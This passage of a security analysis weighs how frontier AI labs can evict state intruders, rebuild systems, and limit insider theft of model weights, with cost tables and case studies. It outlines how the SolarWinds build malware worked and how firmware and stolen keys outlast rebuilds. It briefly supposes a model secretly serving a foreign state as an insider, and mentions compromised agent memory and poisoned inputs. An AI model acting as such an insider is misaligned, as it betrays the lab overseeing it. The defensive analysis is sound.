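Roebuck's remark that organisations struggle with evictions is based on long experience at CISA rather than a count. To calculate how often states get back in, researchers would need a list of evictions that included the uneventful ones, and would have to follow each victim for a year or more. CISA may have some of the data, because it told the agencies worst affected by SolarWinds to report which steps they had finished, which they hadn't, and how much risk remained.

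Famous cases are a poor substitute for such a list. An eviction that fails badly can lead to congressional hearings, while one that works may stay private, which makes failure look more common than it is. But if an intruder survives an eviction unnoticed, the victim will record a success. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

The cases are also less independent than they look. Analysts generally identify the State Department's intruders as Midnight Blizzard, and the United States attributed the SolarWinds operation to the Russian service linked to that group. The intruders' persistence may therefore reflect the abilities of one very capable service more than those of state hackers in general. A frontier lab still has to plan for that kind of attacker.

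The missing failure rate matters a good deal to the case for eviction. Suppose that spies stay for 176 days on average, as estimated from Mandiant's data, and that each failed eviction gives them another stay of the same average length. Suppose also that each eviction is equally likely to fail and that the lab finishes a model every 60 days.

| Share of evictions that fail | Average total stay | Models taken |
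|---|---|---|
| None | 176 days | 3.9 |
| 25% | 235 days | 4.9 |
| 50% | 352 days | 6.9 |
| 75% | 704 days | 12.7 |

If half of all evictions fail, the average total stay doubles, which cancels the benefit of detecting intruders twice as fast. A lab that spends heavily on detection but has never practised an eviction may be getting much less for its money than it thinks. The table probably overstates the loss for a lab that searches harder after the first discovery. However, OPM had strong reasons to search harder and still took 323 days.

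A lab could estimate how often its own evictions would fail by running drills. Its security testers could plant a known number of footholds, such as a backdoor on a network device, a spare administrator account and a copied key, and its defenders could then carry out a full eviction without knowing where the footholds were. If three of ten footholds still worked afterwards, the lab would know which steps to fix. The drill would underestimate the failure rate, because a state might use hiding places the testers hadn't thought of, including the firmware built into the machines.

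## What does a rebuild from clean sources remove, and what survives it?

Eviction removes only the footholds that defenders find. A scheduled clean rebuild also removes those that no search would have found, because it discards the old systems along with any footholds in them.

If a lab rebuilds every 60 days, an intruder who arrives at a random time has 30 days on average before the next rebuild. If the lab also finishes a new model every 60 days, that intruder steals about 1.5 models, compared with 3.9 for the average spy in Mandiant's data. The lab could do slightly better by rebuilding just before it finishes each model, because an intruder who had copied the last model would have to break in again to get the new one. But an intruder who copied a partly trained version the week before the rebuild would still have most of what they wanted.

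These figures assume that the rebuild removes every foothold. Several recent intrusions show why it might not.

### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends scheduled rebuilds to companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), sensitive government information that isn't secret. NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI*, from February 2021, asks them to refresh chosen systems "from a known, trusted state". NIST assumes that some attacks by a skilled, well-funded opponent will succeed given enough time, and that companies may often struggle to tell whether anyone has broken in.

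A refresh, as NIST uses the term, covers applications, settings, data and firmware as well as the operating system. Firmware is the software built into a device that runs before or beneath the operating system.

Each organisation chooses how often to refresh its systems. NIST advises refreshing often enough to stop an attack from spreading but not so often that the system becomes unstable. An earlier draft of the guidance had required a refresh "at least twice annually", according to the security company Tripwire. At that rate, an intruder in a lab would have 91 days on average before the next refresh and would take about 2.5 models.

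A draft revision, NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), still set no interval, but it was more specific about trusted sources, giving offline storage and write-once media as examples. The final version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), replaced the 2021 document in May.

Even the US military doesn't require its contractors to follow this advice. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* includes selected NIST requirements in its strictest level, such as searching for hidden intruders and running a security centre around the clock, but not scheduled refreshes. The certification rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still refers to the 2021 version of the NIST requirements, so the new revision doesn't change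 what contractors have to do.

Refreshing systems is one form of what NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* calls non-persistence, an idea it applies to information, services and connections. An AI lab could delete copies of weights it no longer needs, run a program only for as long as a job takes, and open a link between two data centres only while moving a file. An intruder would then have less to steal and fewer places to remain undetected.

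Most claims about how well this works against spies are predictions. MITRE (2022) matched NIST's resilience measures to known attack techniques and called the measures' likely effects "testable hypotheses", which companies could check by attacking their own systems.

### Servers that last a minute

Researchers at George Mason University took scheduled rebuilding much further with Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance (SCIT), which runs several virtual copies of a server. One copy answers requests from the internet while the system wipes another and restores it to a clean state, and then the two swap. Like Bejtlich, SCIT co-designer Arun Sood expected prevention to fail. He argued for containing the loss in Dark Reading's *New Intrusion Tolerance Technology Treats Attacks as Inevitable*.

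The exposure window is the time a copy spends online before the system wipes it. Sood (2010) described a window of one minute. Bangalore and Sood (2009), in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, tested web servers under load and found that constantly swapping copies slowed responses only a little.

The main drawback of regular cleaning is that it requires extra capacity. If cleaning a server takes as long as its exposure window, the time it runs between cleanings, the operator needs twice as many servers. Huang, Arsenault and Sood (2006) reduced the waste by treating servers in cleaning as spares that could replace failed ones. Longer windows also greatly reduce the overhead. A machine that takes six hours to clean and then runs for 60 days needs only 0.4% extra capacity.

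Wiping a server doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in. *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity* (2014) makes this point about self-cleansing and several similar techniques. If an automated attack takes ten seconds and the server is replaced every minute, the attacker can repeat the attack after each replacement and control the server for 50 seconds of every minute. A university announcement, *New intrusion tolerance software fortifies server security* (2008), said that cleansing would interrupt hackers who steal data slowly to avoid alarms. That helps, but a patient thief can resume where the last download stopped.

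SCIT also suits short jobs, such as web requests that take less than a second, better than long ones, such as training a frontier model, which can take months. The designer has to know how long the longest transaction takes, because wiping a server halfway through would lose the work.

Checkpoints largely solve this problem. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which the lab can resume training after a fault. While training Llama 3, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A lab whose training already recovers from that many faults could probably cope with a planned rebuild every two months. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary of NIST's draft guidance for AI data centres, describes checkpointing as a way to work around faulty hardware without compromising the job's security.

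### When the clean source is tampered: SolarWinds

A rebuild is only as clean as the software that goes into it. In the SolarWinds operation, the intruders tampered with the machines that turned the company's source code into finished updates. Their program, which investigators named SUNSPOT, worked like this:

1. It checked every second whether the machine had started to build Orion, SolarWinds' network management product.
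2. When a build began, it swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor.
3. When the build ended, it put the original file back.
4. SolarWinds then signed the finished update with its genuine certificate, as usual.

Anyone who inspected the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, and customers who checked the signature on an update would have found it valid. The company began releasing tampered updates in March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders used the backdoor to penetrate further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

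A customer who had wiped its Orion server that spring and reinstalled the latest version would have installed the backdoor again. Rebuilding SolarWinds' own build machines would have helped only until June 2020, when the intruders removed SUNSPOT from them, six months before anyone discovered the operation. A rebuild in July would have removed nothing from those machines, while the backdoor was still running on customers' networks.

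SolarWinds later redesigned its build system. It now creates each build machine for a single job and destroys it afterwards, so a program like SUNSPOT can't wait on a machine for the next release. It also builds the same code in parallel in separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in each environment without anyone noticing.

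This is a good model for an AI lab, but parallel builds only catch tampering during the build. If an intruder adds the backdoor to the stored source code, every environment produces the same tampered program, so the outputs match. The environments also need independent tools. Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a tampered compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) can put a backdoor into everything it builds, including new copies of itself. A lab can guard against this by using an unrelated compiler in one of its environments.

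### Firmware that outlasts a reinstall

In September 2025, Cisco and CISA warned that state-backed hackers were breaking into Cisco firewalls through two zero-day flaws. On some older models, the hackers had changed the firmware that starts the device. Because this firmware runs before the operating system, they kept their access through reboots and software upgrades. Installing the fixed software could therefore fix the two flaws without removing the intruder.

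Cisco found no successful firmware tampering on newer models, which check that their startup software is genuine before running it. Replacing old equipment is usually a way to keep intruders out, but here it also determined whether a software upgrade could remove the intruder.

In May 2023, Barracuda, which makes email security appliances, discovered that hackers had been using a zero-day in its devices since October 2022. It sent out a fix within a day or two, but in June it told affected customers to replace their appliances even if they had installed the fix. Investigators linked the hackers to China.

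Mandiant found that the hackers had hidden one backdoor in the configuration data of certain appliances. A customer who saved those settings and loaded them into a replacement device could have infected it too. Settings look harmless and take a long time to re-create, so people are likely to copy them without checking.

### Keys that still work

A rebuild also doesn't cancel stolen secrets, such as those Midnight Blizzard used against Microsoft. In an earlier attack, which began in May 2023, hackers linked to China used a signing key from 2016 to read email hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft's systems used such keys to confirm that a person had logged in, so the hackers could forge proof of login on their own computers. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for government and company mailboxes too. The hackers got into the email of 22 organisations and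 more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

If Microsoft had rebuilt every server it owned in 2022, the stolen key would still have worked. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft used to replace these keys by hand. It stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had not finished building an automated system to replace them or set up an alarm to warn staff about old keys. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

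Labs could easily make the same mistake. Replacing a key can break any program that depends on it, and the benefit is invisible if nobody has stolen the key. It is probably safest to issue keys that expire automatically after hours or days unless staff renew them, so that nobody has to remember to cancel them. A few master keys will still need to last longer, and the lab should practise replacing those before an emergency.

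### Rebuilding a lab, layer by layer

No lab has published what a full rebuild would involve. The costs in this table are rough estimates for a large lab with several thousand staff.

| Layer | What a rebuild needs | Estimated cost | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system (accounts and logins) | New servers and master keys, and a review of every administrator account | Weeks of specialist work and about a day of login trouble | Accounts and permissions, including any the intruder added |
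| Build pipeline | Single-use machines, trusted compilers and a parallel build to compare | Months to set up, then about twice the usual computing for each build | Source code and outside software |
| Laptops | A fresh installation or a clean spare | About an hour per person | Personal files, and firmware unless the lab replaces it |
| Cluster management | New control servers, made from reviewed settings, and new keys | Hours to days in which no new jobs can start | Settings and job scripts |
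| GPU server firmware | A trusted copy for every component | About six hours per server if automated, far more by hand | Any component the lab can't check |
| Code | A comparison with an older trusted copy and a review of the changes | Weeks of review | Nearly everything |
| Checkpoints | Copies that nobody can alter, with a recorded hash of each | Hours to check, months to retrain | Anything the intruder did to the model during training |

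The lab has to rebuild the identity system and cluster management before the thousands of machines that rely on them, because an intruder who controls the identity system can log in to new machines as an administrator. It also has to replace the software on laptops at about the same time, because an engineer's infected laptop can capture the new passwords. If 5,000 people each lose an hour of work, at $200 an hour, replacing the laptop software costs the lab $1 million, which is cheap compared with stopping a cluster.

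#### GPU servers

Firmware is the hardest layer to clean at scale. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes server designs, notes that accelerators, storage drives and other parts typically each run their own firmware. A GPU server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server even when its main system is off. An intruder in that controller could survive even if everything else were reinstalled.

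The lab therefore needs a trusted copy of the firmware for every kind of component. Singh (2026) explains in *nvidia-pcm* that nearly identical GPU servers often need separate firmware because of small differences in their parts or cooling. Singh, an engineer at NVIDIA, wrote a tool that lets a single firmware version work on several kinds of server. This leaves fewer versions to check, but a tampered version would reach more machines.

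Updating firmware through the device itself doesn't always remove malware. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, malware in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. It blocked firmware updates while displaying a message that they had succeeded. The surest alternative is for a technician to connect directly to the chip that stores the firmware and rewrite it. At half an hour per server, 25,000 servers would take 50 technicians about six weeks.

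Spot checks would be quicker, but they are better at finding widespread tampering than the few changes a careful spy might make. If an intruder had altered ten of those 25,000 servers, checking 300 at random would have about an 11% chance of finding at least one.

Ideally, the lab could verify what firmware each chip is running. In remote attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a report on the firmware it has loaded, and another computer compares the report with a list of trusted versions. Cybersecurity News recommends checking the firmware of GPUs and management controllers between training runs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also wants servers that can restore corrupted firmware automatically. Attestation and automatic recovery together would make a firmware rebuild much cheaper, because the lab would need to send technicians only to machines that failed.

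Current chips don't fully support this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reaching RAND's highest security level, calls for accelerators that handle weights to run only signed code and to protect themselves even if the rest of the server is compromised. It notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the server's main processor for some of these protections. New hardware features take years to develop, so labs have to request them long before they need them.

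The main processor's protections can fail too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. Someone with that secret could forge a report that a machine was running up-to-date firmware. Newer processors may not have the same weakness, but a lab shouldn't treat a good attestation report as proof that a server is clean.

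#### Code

A lab writes its own source code, so it can't get a clean version from a manufacturer. It can only go back to a copy it trusts and review what has changed since. If 1,000 engineers, with their AI tools, each make five changes a working day, they make about 1.25 million changes a year. People couldn't review them all again, but AI could read them and pass the suspicious ones to staff.

A rebuild can also introduce a new backdoor through outside software. In 2024 a programmer noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had added it after about two years of useful contributions. A lab that rebuilt shortly before this discovery, with the newest version of everything, could have installed the backdoor. Waiting a few weeks before adopting new versions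 would give others time to find such tampering, but it would also delay fixes for known flaws.

A rebuild also can't take back what an intruder has learned about the code's weak points.

#### Checkpoints and AI agents

A lab is unlikely to discard months of training over possible tampering. It can instead compare each checkpoint's hash with the one it recorded when it saved the file. At one gigabyte per second, checking a two-terabyte checkpoint takes about 33 minutes. The comparison works only if the intruder couldn't also change the recorded hash, so the lab has to store the recorded hashes separately.

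Some checkpoints use a common older file format that can run a program when someone opens the file, so an intruder who altered one could get back into a freshly rebuilt server. Formats that store only data avoid this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a reset should include the files used with a model, such as its templates and the software that loads it, as well as the weights.

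A matching hash shows only that nobody changed the file after the lab saved it. If an intruder had already altered the training data or the training program, the trusted copy contains the effects. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends protecting weights and training data from tampering, then testing finished models for hidden behaviour. Tampering is a smaller worry for theft than for sabotage, because a thief who only wants copies of the weights has little reason to alter the model. But labs now let their models write code and operate computers, and a model that secretly served a foreign state could act as an insider.

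AI agents also need cleaning, because they may keep notes from earlier work, install add-ons and hold passwords for the systems they use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends rebuilding an agent's memory from records of known origin. If an add-on is compromised, the paper recommends uninstalling it, rebuilding the software environment it ran in and replacing every credential it could reach. A lab that wiped an agent's server and then restored its memory from last week's backup could bring the compromise back, as restoring Barracuda's saved settings could have done.

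### What a rebuild might cost

Epoch AI estimates that the hardware in xAI's Colossus cluster cost about $7 billion in March 2025, when the cluster had 200,000 AI chips. If the hardware is useful for four years, a day of the whole cluster's time is worth about $4.8 million. That figure leaves out staff, buildings and any lost sales, so the totals below are underestimates.

CISA expected agencies to be offline for three to five days while they removed the SolarWinds intruders. A cluster could stop for three days, or the lab could take servers out a few at a time. These are the estimated costs, assuming that a server in a gradual rebuild is out of use for six hours:

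| Method | One rebuild | Six a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole cluster for three days | $14 million | $86 million |
| Rebuild a few servers at a time | $1.2 million | $7 million |

The $10 million per reset in the earlier FlipIt example would pay for about two days of full shutdown. With six three-day shutdowns a year, the lab would also lose 18 days of training, nearly a third of the time it takes to produce a model. For a lab in a close race, the lost time could matter more than the money. A larger cluster would cost proportionally more to stop, and today's labs may have several.

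A gradual rebuild is much cheaper, but an intruder on an old server could infect the new ones as they come online. To prevent this, the lab would need to put rebuilt servers on a separate network with new keys and its own management system, and transfer only files the lab had checked from the old network. Running both networks at once would take more engineering than the table includes.

Some servers will also fail when technicians replace their firmware. If each server holds eight chips, the cluster has about 25,000 servers, costing $280,000 each. If one in a thousand broke beyond repair, each rebuild would cost another $7 million, far more than the computing time lost in the gradual method. Most failures are probably repairable, but a lab should test this on a small batch first.

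A cheaper rebuild that skips firmware or old keys would leave some intruders in place. Suppose the lab rebuilds every 60 days, but 30% of intruders have a foothold in something the rebuild skips. If those intruders stay for 176 days, the average for spies in Mandiant's data, and the others stay for 30 days, the average stay is about 74 days, and the average intruder takes 2.2 models instead of 1.5.

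From there, rebuilding every 30 days would lower the average to about 2.1 models. Keeping the 60-day schedule but covering half of the hiding places the lab now misses would lower it to about 1.9. In this example, covering more layers therefore lowers the average about twice as much as rebuilding twice as often. The advantage would probably grow over time, because a state that kept losing its footholds in ordinary servers would start looking for the equipment and keys that the lab never replaces.

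## Does rotating staff end a recruited insider's access?

A recruited employee keeps their access even after a perfect rebuild, because the lab gives them a login for the clean systems. Rotating staff could counter this in three ways. It takes away the access that came with the employee's old post. It can also break up a corrupt relationship, such as one between an official and a company that pays bribes. And the employee's replacement may notice what they were hiding.

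Most of the evidence on rotation concerns bribery and bank fraud, where rotation helps by separating partners or by bringing in a successor who may notice the fraud. Against espionage, taking away access matters most, because a spy's main partner is a handler at an intelligence service, whom the lab can't reassign, and a spy who copies files leaves less for a successor to find than an embezzler does.

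### Bribes between strangers

In 1998 the German government decided to regularly rotate officials in posts vulnerable to corruption. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, mostly on students (*Staff Rotation*, 1999).

In each round, a player acting as a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency. If the official accepted, they received three times the offer. The official then made either an honest or a corrupt decision. An honest decision paid both players 36 talers, while a corrupt one paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and cost each of the 16 other participants 3. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

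A selfish official would take the bribe and then decide honestly, since the corrupt decision paid them six talers less. Bribery therefore works only if officials return the favour, which they might do in the hope of another bribe. In an earlier experiment, 18 fixed pairs had played 30 rounds. Abbink had 54 new participants play the same game, but matched them at random in every round.

| | Same partner | Random partner each round |
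|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Firms with a fixed partner offered 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one. With random partners, the difference was 1.20 talers, because firms couldn't direct the reward to the official who had helped them.

Later experiments had mostly similar results. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers.

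A spy and their handler are more like the fixed pairs. The handler deals with the same engineer for years and can pay for each delivery, whichever team the engineer works on. RANE's *Industrial Espionage Keeping an Eye on the Quiet Guy* (2018) describes company spies who supply their handlers for months, years or decades. Rotation might even make such a spy more useful by giving them access to one project after another.

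### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks use required absences to expose fraud. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve asks banks to keep traders, wire-transfer staff and others in sensitive jobs away from work for at least two consecutive weeks. Meanwhile, the bank should block their remote access, stop colleagues from carrying out their instructions, and have somebody else do their daily work. It can move people to other duties instead of sending them on leave.

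The Federal Reserve reasoned that most fraud and embezzlement requires the wrongdoer's continual presence. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also recommends two weeks of leave, but BankersOnline's *Bankers' Time Off* explains that FDIC examiners can accept a different policy if the bank's board reviews it every year. The Oklahoma Bankers Association (2021) describes a case in which prosecutors accused a New York bank employee of stealing $1.7 million. The alleged theft was discovered when illness forced the employee to take leave.

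The best available figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose latest study covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) reports that frauds at organisations with job rotation or mandatory holidays had a median loss of $65,000 and lasted eight months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months at organisations with neither. ACFE also lists refusing to take holidays among the warning signs that accompany the largest losses.

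These differences probably overstate the effect of rotation. In the same data, organisations with a code of conduct lost half as much per fraud as those without one, and a code alone is unlikely to halve losses. Organisations that adopt one control tend to adopt others, and rotation is four times as common among those with at least 100 employees as among smaller ones. The study also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

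Mandatory leave would probably catch fewer spies than embezzlers. An embezzler has to keep adjusting the accounts to hide missing money, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A spy could take two weeks off without anything looking wrong, then return and copy whatever the lab had finished in the meantime.

The practice may still be worth adopting because it takes little effort. While an engineer is away, the lab can suspend all their credentials and have a colleague account for every program that runs under their name. A scheduled job that sends files to an unfamiliar server would then be easy to notice. But a spy who only reads files they need for their work, and photographs the screen, would leave no such program to find.

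### An insider in FlipIt

Jiao and colleagues added an insider to FlipIt, a game between an attacker who breaks into a system and a defender who resets it. While the defender controls the system, the insider leaks some share of what it holds, up to a fixed maximum, but never takes control.

The defender doesn't know which of three kinds of insider they face. An inadvertent insider leaks by mistake. A malicious one steals for their own profit, and may hold back if the defender controls too little to be worth stealing. A corrupt one works for the attacker, who pays them more than they lose by leaking. Because neither the pay nor the loss depends on what the defender does, a corrupt insider always leaks the maximum.

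When the defender resets more often than the attacker breaks in, their score against a corrupt insider is

score = 1 − largest share the insider can leak − (cost of a reset ÷ cost of a break-in).

In the earlier example, where a break-in costs 1.5 times as much as a reset, the defender scores 0.33 without an insider. An insider who can leak a fifth of the system's contents lowers the score to 0.13, and one who can leak a third or more lowers it to zero.

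More frequent resets don't solve the problem. In this range, the defender's best reset schedule is the same with or without a corrupt insider, since a reset doesn't remove the insider. The game also has no move that replaces the insider, so it can't show how well rotation works. It does suggest reducing how much any one person can leak, which a lab can do without rotating staff by giving each person access to less.

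### What rotation would do in a lab

Rotating staff may increase the risk of theft because it gives more people access. In Nevo's example, 50 employees each have a 2% chance of stealing the weights. If the same people keep their posts for three years, the chance that at least one steals the weights is 64%. If the lab replaces all of them every year, 150 people have had access by the end, and the chance rises to 95%.

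Rotation lowers the chance that the lab has a thief in all three years from 64% to 26%. The chance of having a thief in any given year is 64% under either policy, so the lab loses about as many models on average. Rotation makes a long run of thefts less likely but at least one theft more likely, so it is the worse policy for a lab that fears one dangerous model getting out.

The calculation assumes that the thieves are already disloyal when they get access. Rotation works better if the intelligence service has to recruit people after they take up a sensitive post. Suppose recruitment takes nine months and the lab finishes a model every 60 days. An engineer who holds the post for three years can then steal for 27 months and take about 15 models. If three engineers serve a year each instead, the service has to start recruiting again with each one and gets only three months of access from each,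 enough to steal seven or eight models in all.

That advantage depends on having enough qualified people. If only 60 people can do 50 sensitive jobs, most of those who leave a post will soon have to return to one, and a recruited engineer will regain access without any further effort by the service. Rotation also takes up working time. If each move takes a month of work, rotating 50 people every year uses more than four years of skilled labour each time. Abbink's experiment did not account for this lost work.

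Rotation can also leave people with more access than before. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, drew on more than 3,000 insider cases collected by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme. They warn that organisations often grant the access a new job requires without cancelling the old access. A lab that rotated people this way could end up with engineers who can access three teams' systems. Gardner and colleagues recommend checking a person's permissions whenever they change roles and at least once a year.

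Even with a well-run rotation, a researcher who moves to another team still remembers how the last model was trained, and some of the most valuable secrets are short enough to explain in a conversation. The researcher's successor has to learn the same secrets, so each rotation increases the number of people who could pass them on.

### Fewer people, and two at a time

The same 2% figure allows a rough comparison with other measures. The table shows the chance over three years that the lab has enough disloyal people to steal the weights, assuming each person decides independently.

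| Arrangement | One person can copy the weights | Copying takes two people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people with access | 64% | 26% |
| 50 posts, new people every year | 95% | |
| 10 people with access | 18% | 2% |

Limiting access to ten people and requiring two of them to approve any copy is far better than either measure alone. The two-person figures assume that any two disloyal employees can find each other and work together, which is probably too pessimistic unless they serve the same state. But the figures also assume that honest colleagues check what they approve. If a tired engineer approves every request, a lone spy can make a copy without an accomplice.

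Gardner and colleagues recommend the two-person rule partly because people are less likely to do wrong if they need a colleague's cooperation. They add that employees can easily bypass a separation of duties that exists only as a written policy, so the lab's software should block anyone from copying weights without a second approval.

Abbink's result is useful here because a spy who needs someone else's approval has to find an accomplice inside the lab. If the lab picks approvers at random, the spy can't rely on one friendly colleague. With 19 possible approvers, one of them an accomplice, each request has about a 5% chance of reaching the accomplice. The spy could withdraw any request that reaches someone else and try again, with an even chance of success after 13 requests, so the lab should look into requests that people repeatedly make and withdraw.

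Expiring access does part of what rotation is supposed to do, without moving anyone. An engineer requests access to the weights for a particular task, and it ends automatically after a few hours. An engineer who needs eight hours a month has access for about 1% of the year. Eight hours may be enough to copy a file, so this won't stop a spy with a plausible task. But an engineer who needs access only twice a year has two chances to steal in a year when the lab finishes about six models, and each request leaves a record.

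Continuous vetting means checking employees throughout their careers instead of only when they join. Fraud cases show why one early check isn't enough. The Software Engineering Institute's *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector* (2012) found that insiders had been in their jobs for more than five years on average before they began stealing, and that employers took nearly three more years to notice. In ACFE's cases, 88% of background checks on people who later committed fraud found nothing worrying. That figure excludes people who weren't hired because of their checks, so it doesn't show that such checks are useless.

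Vetting can produce many false alarms. According to Folsom Local News, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign. Suppose that spies show signs just as often, that one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and that 10% of honest employees also show a sign. Fewer than one in 100 flagged employees would be a spy. Vetting can suggest whose access to examine, but a lab that treated every sign as evidence of spying would mostly accuse innocent people, and might make some of them easier to recruit.

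### Insiders the lab doesn't employ

Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders", and some of these insiders may work for the cloud companies whose machines run its models. In an online exchange, a critic argued that the policy's definition, based on access to systems that process weights, includes data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, who could get physical access to the machines.

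An Anthropic employee replied that most people who fit the definition would be inside the company, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to weights. The employee had understood the term to mean people with that authorisation, and didn't know why the policy was worded differently. On that reading, the standard is supposed to stop a technician who can touch a server but has no permission to read the weights. The critic still thought that hundreds of outsiders, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to get the weights.

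Part of the disagreement is about hardware. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff could not read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to machines have a long record of defeating such protections. Gardner and colleagues had also warned that cloud employees ultimately control the hardware and can typically copy disks or alter the hypervisor.

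Even low estimates of insider risk are a problem for rotation. If 200 people at partner firms could get the weights and each had a 0.1% chance of stealing them, there would be an 18% chance that at least one would. Ten of the lab's own employees would pose about the same risk if each had a 2% chance. Anthropic can't reassign Amazon's technicians, and if Amazon rotated them itself, more people would pass through the sensitive posts.

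Gardner and colleagues advise labs to write vetting requirements into their contracts and ask for independent audits, but a lab still has to trust the partner to carry them out. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted from the people who maintain it would protect against all 200, if it can withstand someone who is able to open the case.

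## How far can a lab raise the cost of first entry?

Experts recommend many protections for labs besides encrypting weights so that technicians can't read them. RAND lists the minimum protections for each of its five security levels, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Thiergart and colleagues give more detail on part of the list for SL5, the highest level, in a draft standard. Contributors included the head of information security at OpenAI, the deputy head of information security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA.

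### What SL4 and SL5 involve

At SL4, RAND assumes that attackers have many zero-days and methods years ahead of public knowledge. A lab therefore needs four independent layers of security, so that a flaw in one doesn't compromise the others. It keeps the weights on isolated machines and uses confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected part of a chip that the rest of the machine can't read. It also audits the code inside its hardware, allows only approved programs to run, periodically tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors.

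SL5 doubles the number of layers to eight. The weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for those of models that serve customers. Nobody works near the weights without supervision. The lab makes its own software and hardware or gets them from extremely reliable sources. It also protects executives and others who handle sensitive material, since a state could threaten them.

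The draft standard describes the attacker more precisely, as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard's main defence is an air-gapped network, which has no link to any outside network. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks that hold the weights and the machines that need to read them. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed, so researchers can't use it to try out code as they write it.

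The rooms follow American government rules for handling secret intelligence. They have no windows, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out. The rules ban phones and other wireless devices. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs an escort.

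Vetting has five levels. All staff fill in a form modelled on the government's security clearance questionnaire, and the lab also interviews staff at the two highest levels and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. The lab also has to keep a list of suppliers, inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, and test a sample of its AI chips before accepting them. Incoming data stays in a separate area until the lab has screened it for content designed to attack its models.

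Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help, because it can use only information that it can lawfully get. They also say that nobody has a reliable way to screen data for attacks by a sophisticated opponent. They are unsure whether a long-distance link between two sites can withstand an attack by a state, even with encryption devices from two different makers in series.

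Some smaller problems could cause as much trouble in practice. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely a lab can monitor its staff. Labs hire many people from abroad, and the standard has no settled way to screen them as thoroughly as Americans. The standard also lets a company's own security chief certify its rooms, and that certification may mean little without a government inspector.

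### Do experts treat prevention and detection as rivals?

The table sorts the 17 measures RAND adds at SL5 and the 43 controls in the draft standard by main purpose. Several fit more than one row, so only large differences mean much.

| Main purpose | Examples | RAND's additions at SL5 | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing first entry | Guards, vetting, supplier checks | 6 | 29 |
| Internal barriers | Isolated storage, signed code, two-person approval | 4 | 10 |
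| Limiting outgoing data | Transfer caps, radio shielding | 3 | 3 |
| Detection | Device inspections, monitoring of staff | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery | Eviction, clean rebuilds | 0 | 0 |
| Several at once | Eight independent layers | 3 | 0 |

RAND introduces most of its detection measures at lower levels, and SL5 includes those measures too, so these counts overstate how heavily the experts favour prevention. SL3 requires frequent searches for signs of an intruder, comparisons of systems with a clean baseline, and honeypots, which are decoys that only an intruder would touch. SL4 adds several more detection measures, including tamper-resistant logs and alarms for odd behaviour. A lab needs funded plans for rapid incident response as early as SL2.

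The draft standard leaves out most detection because it covers only measures that a lab has to start years ahead, such as buildings and chips, whereas a lab can extend its logs in weeks. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to add most of the controls from existing government standards.

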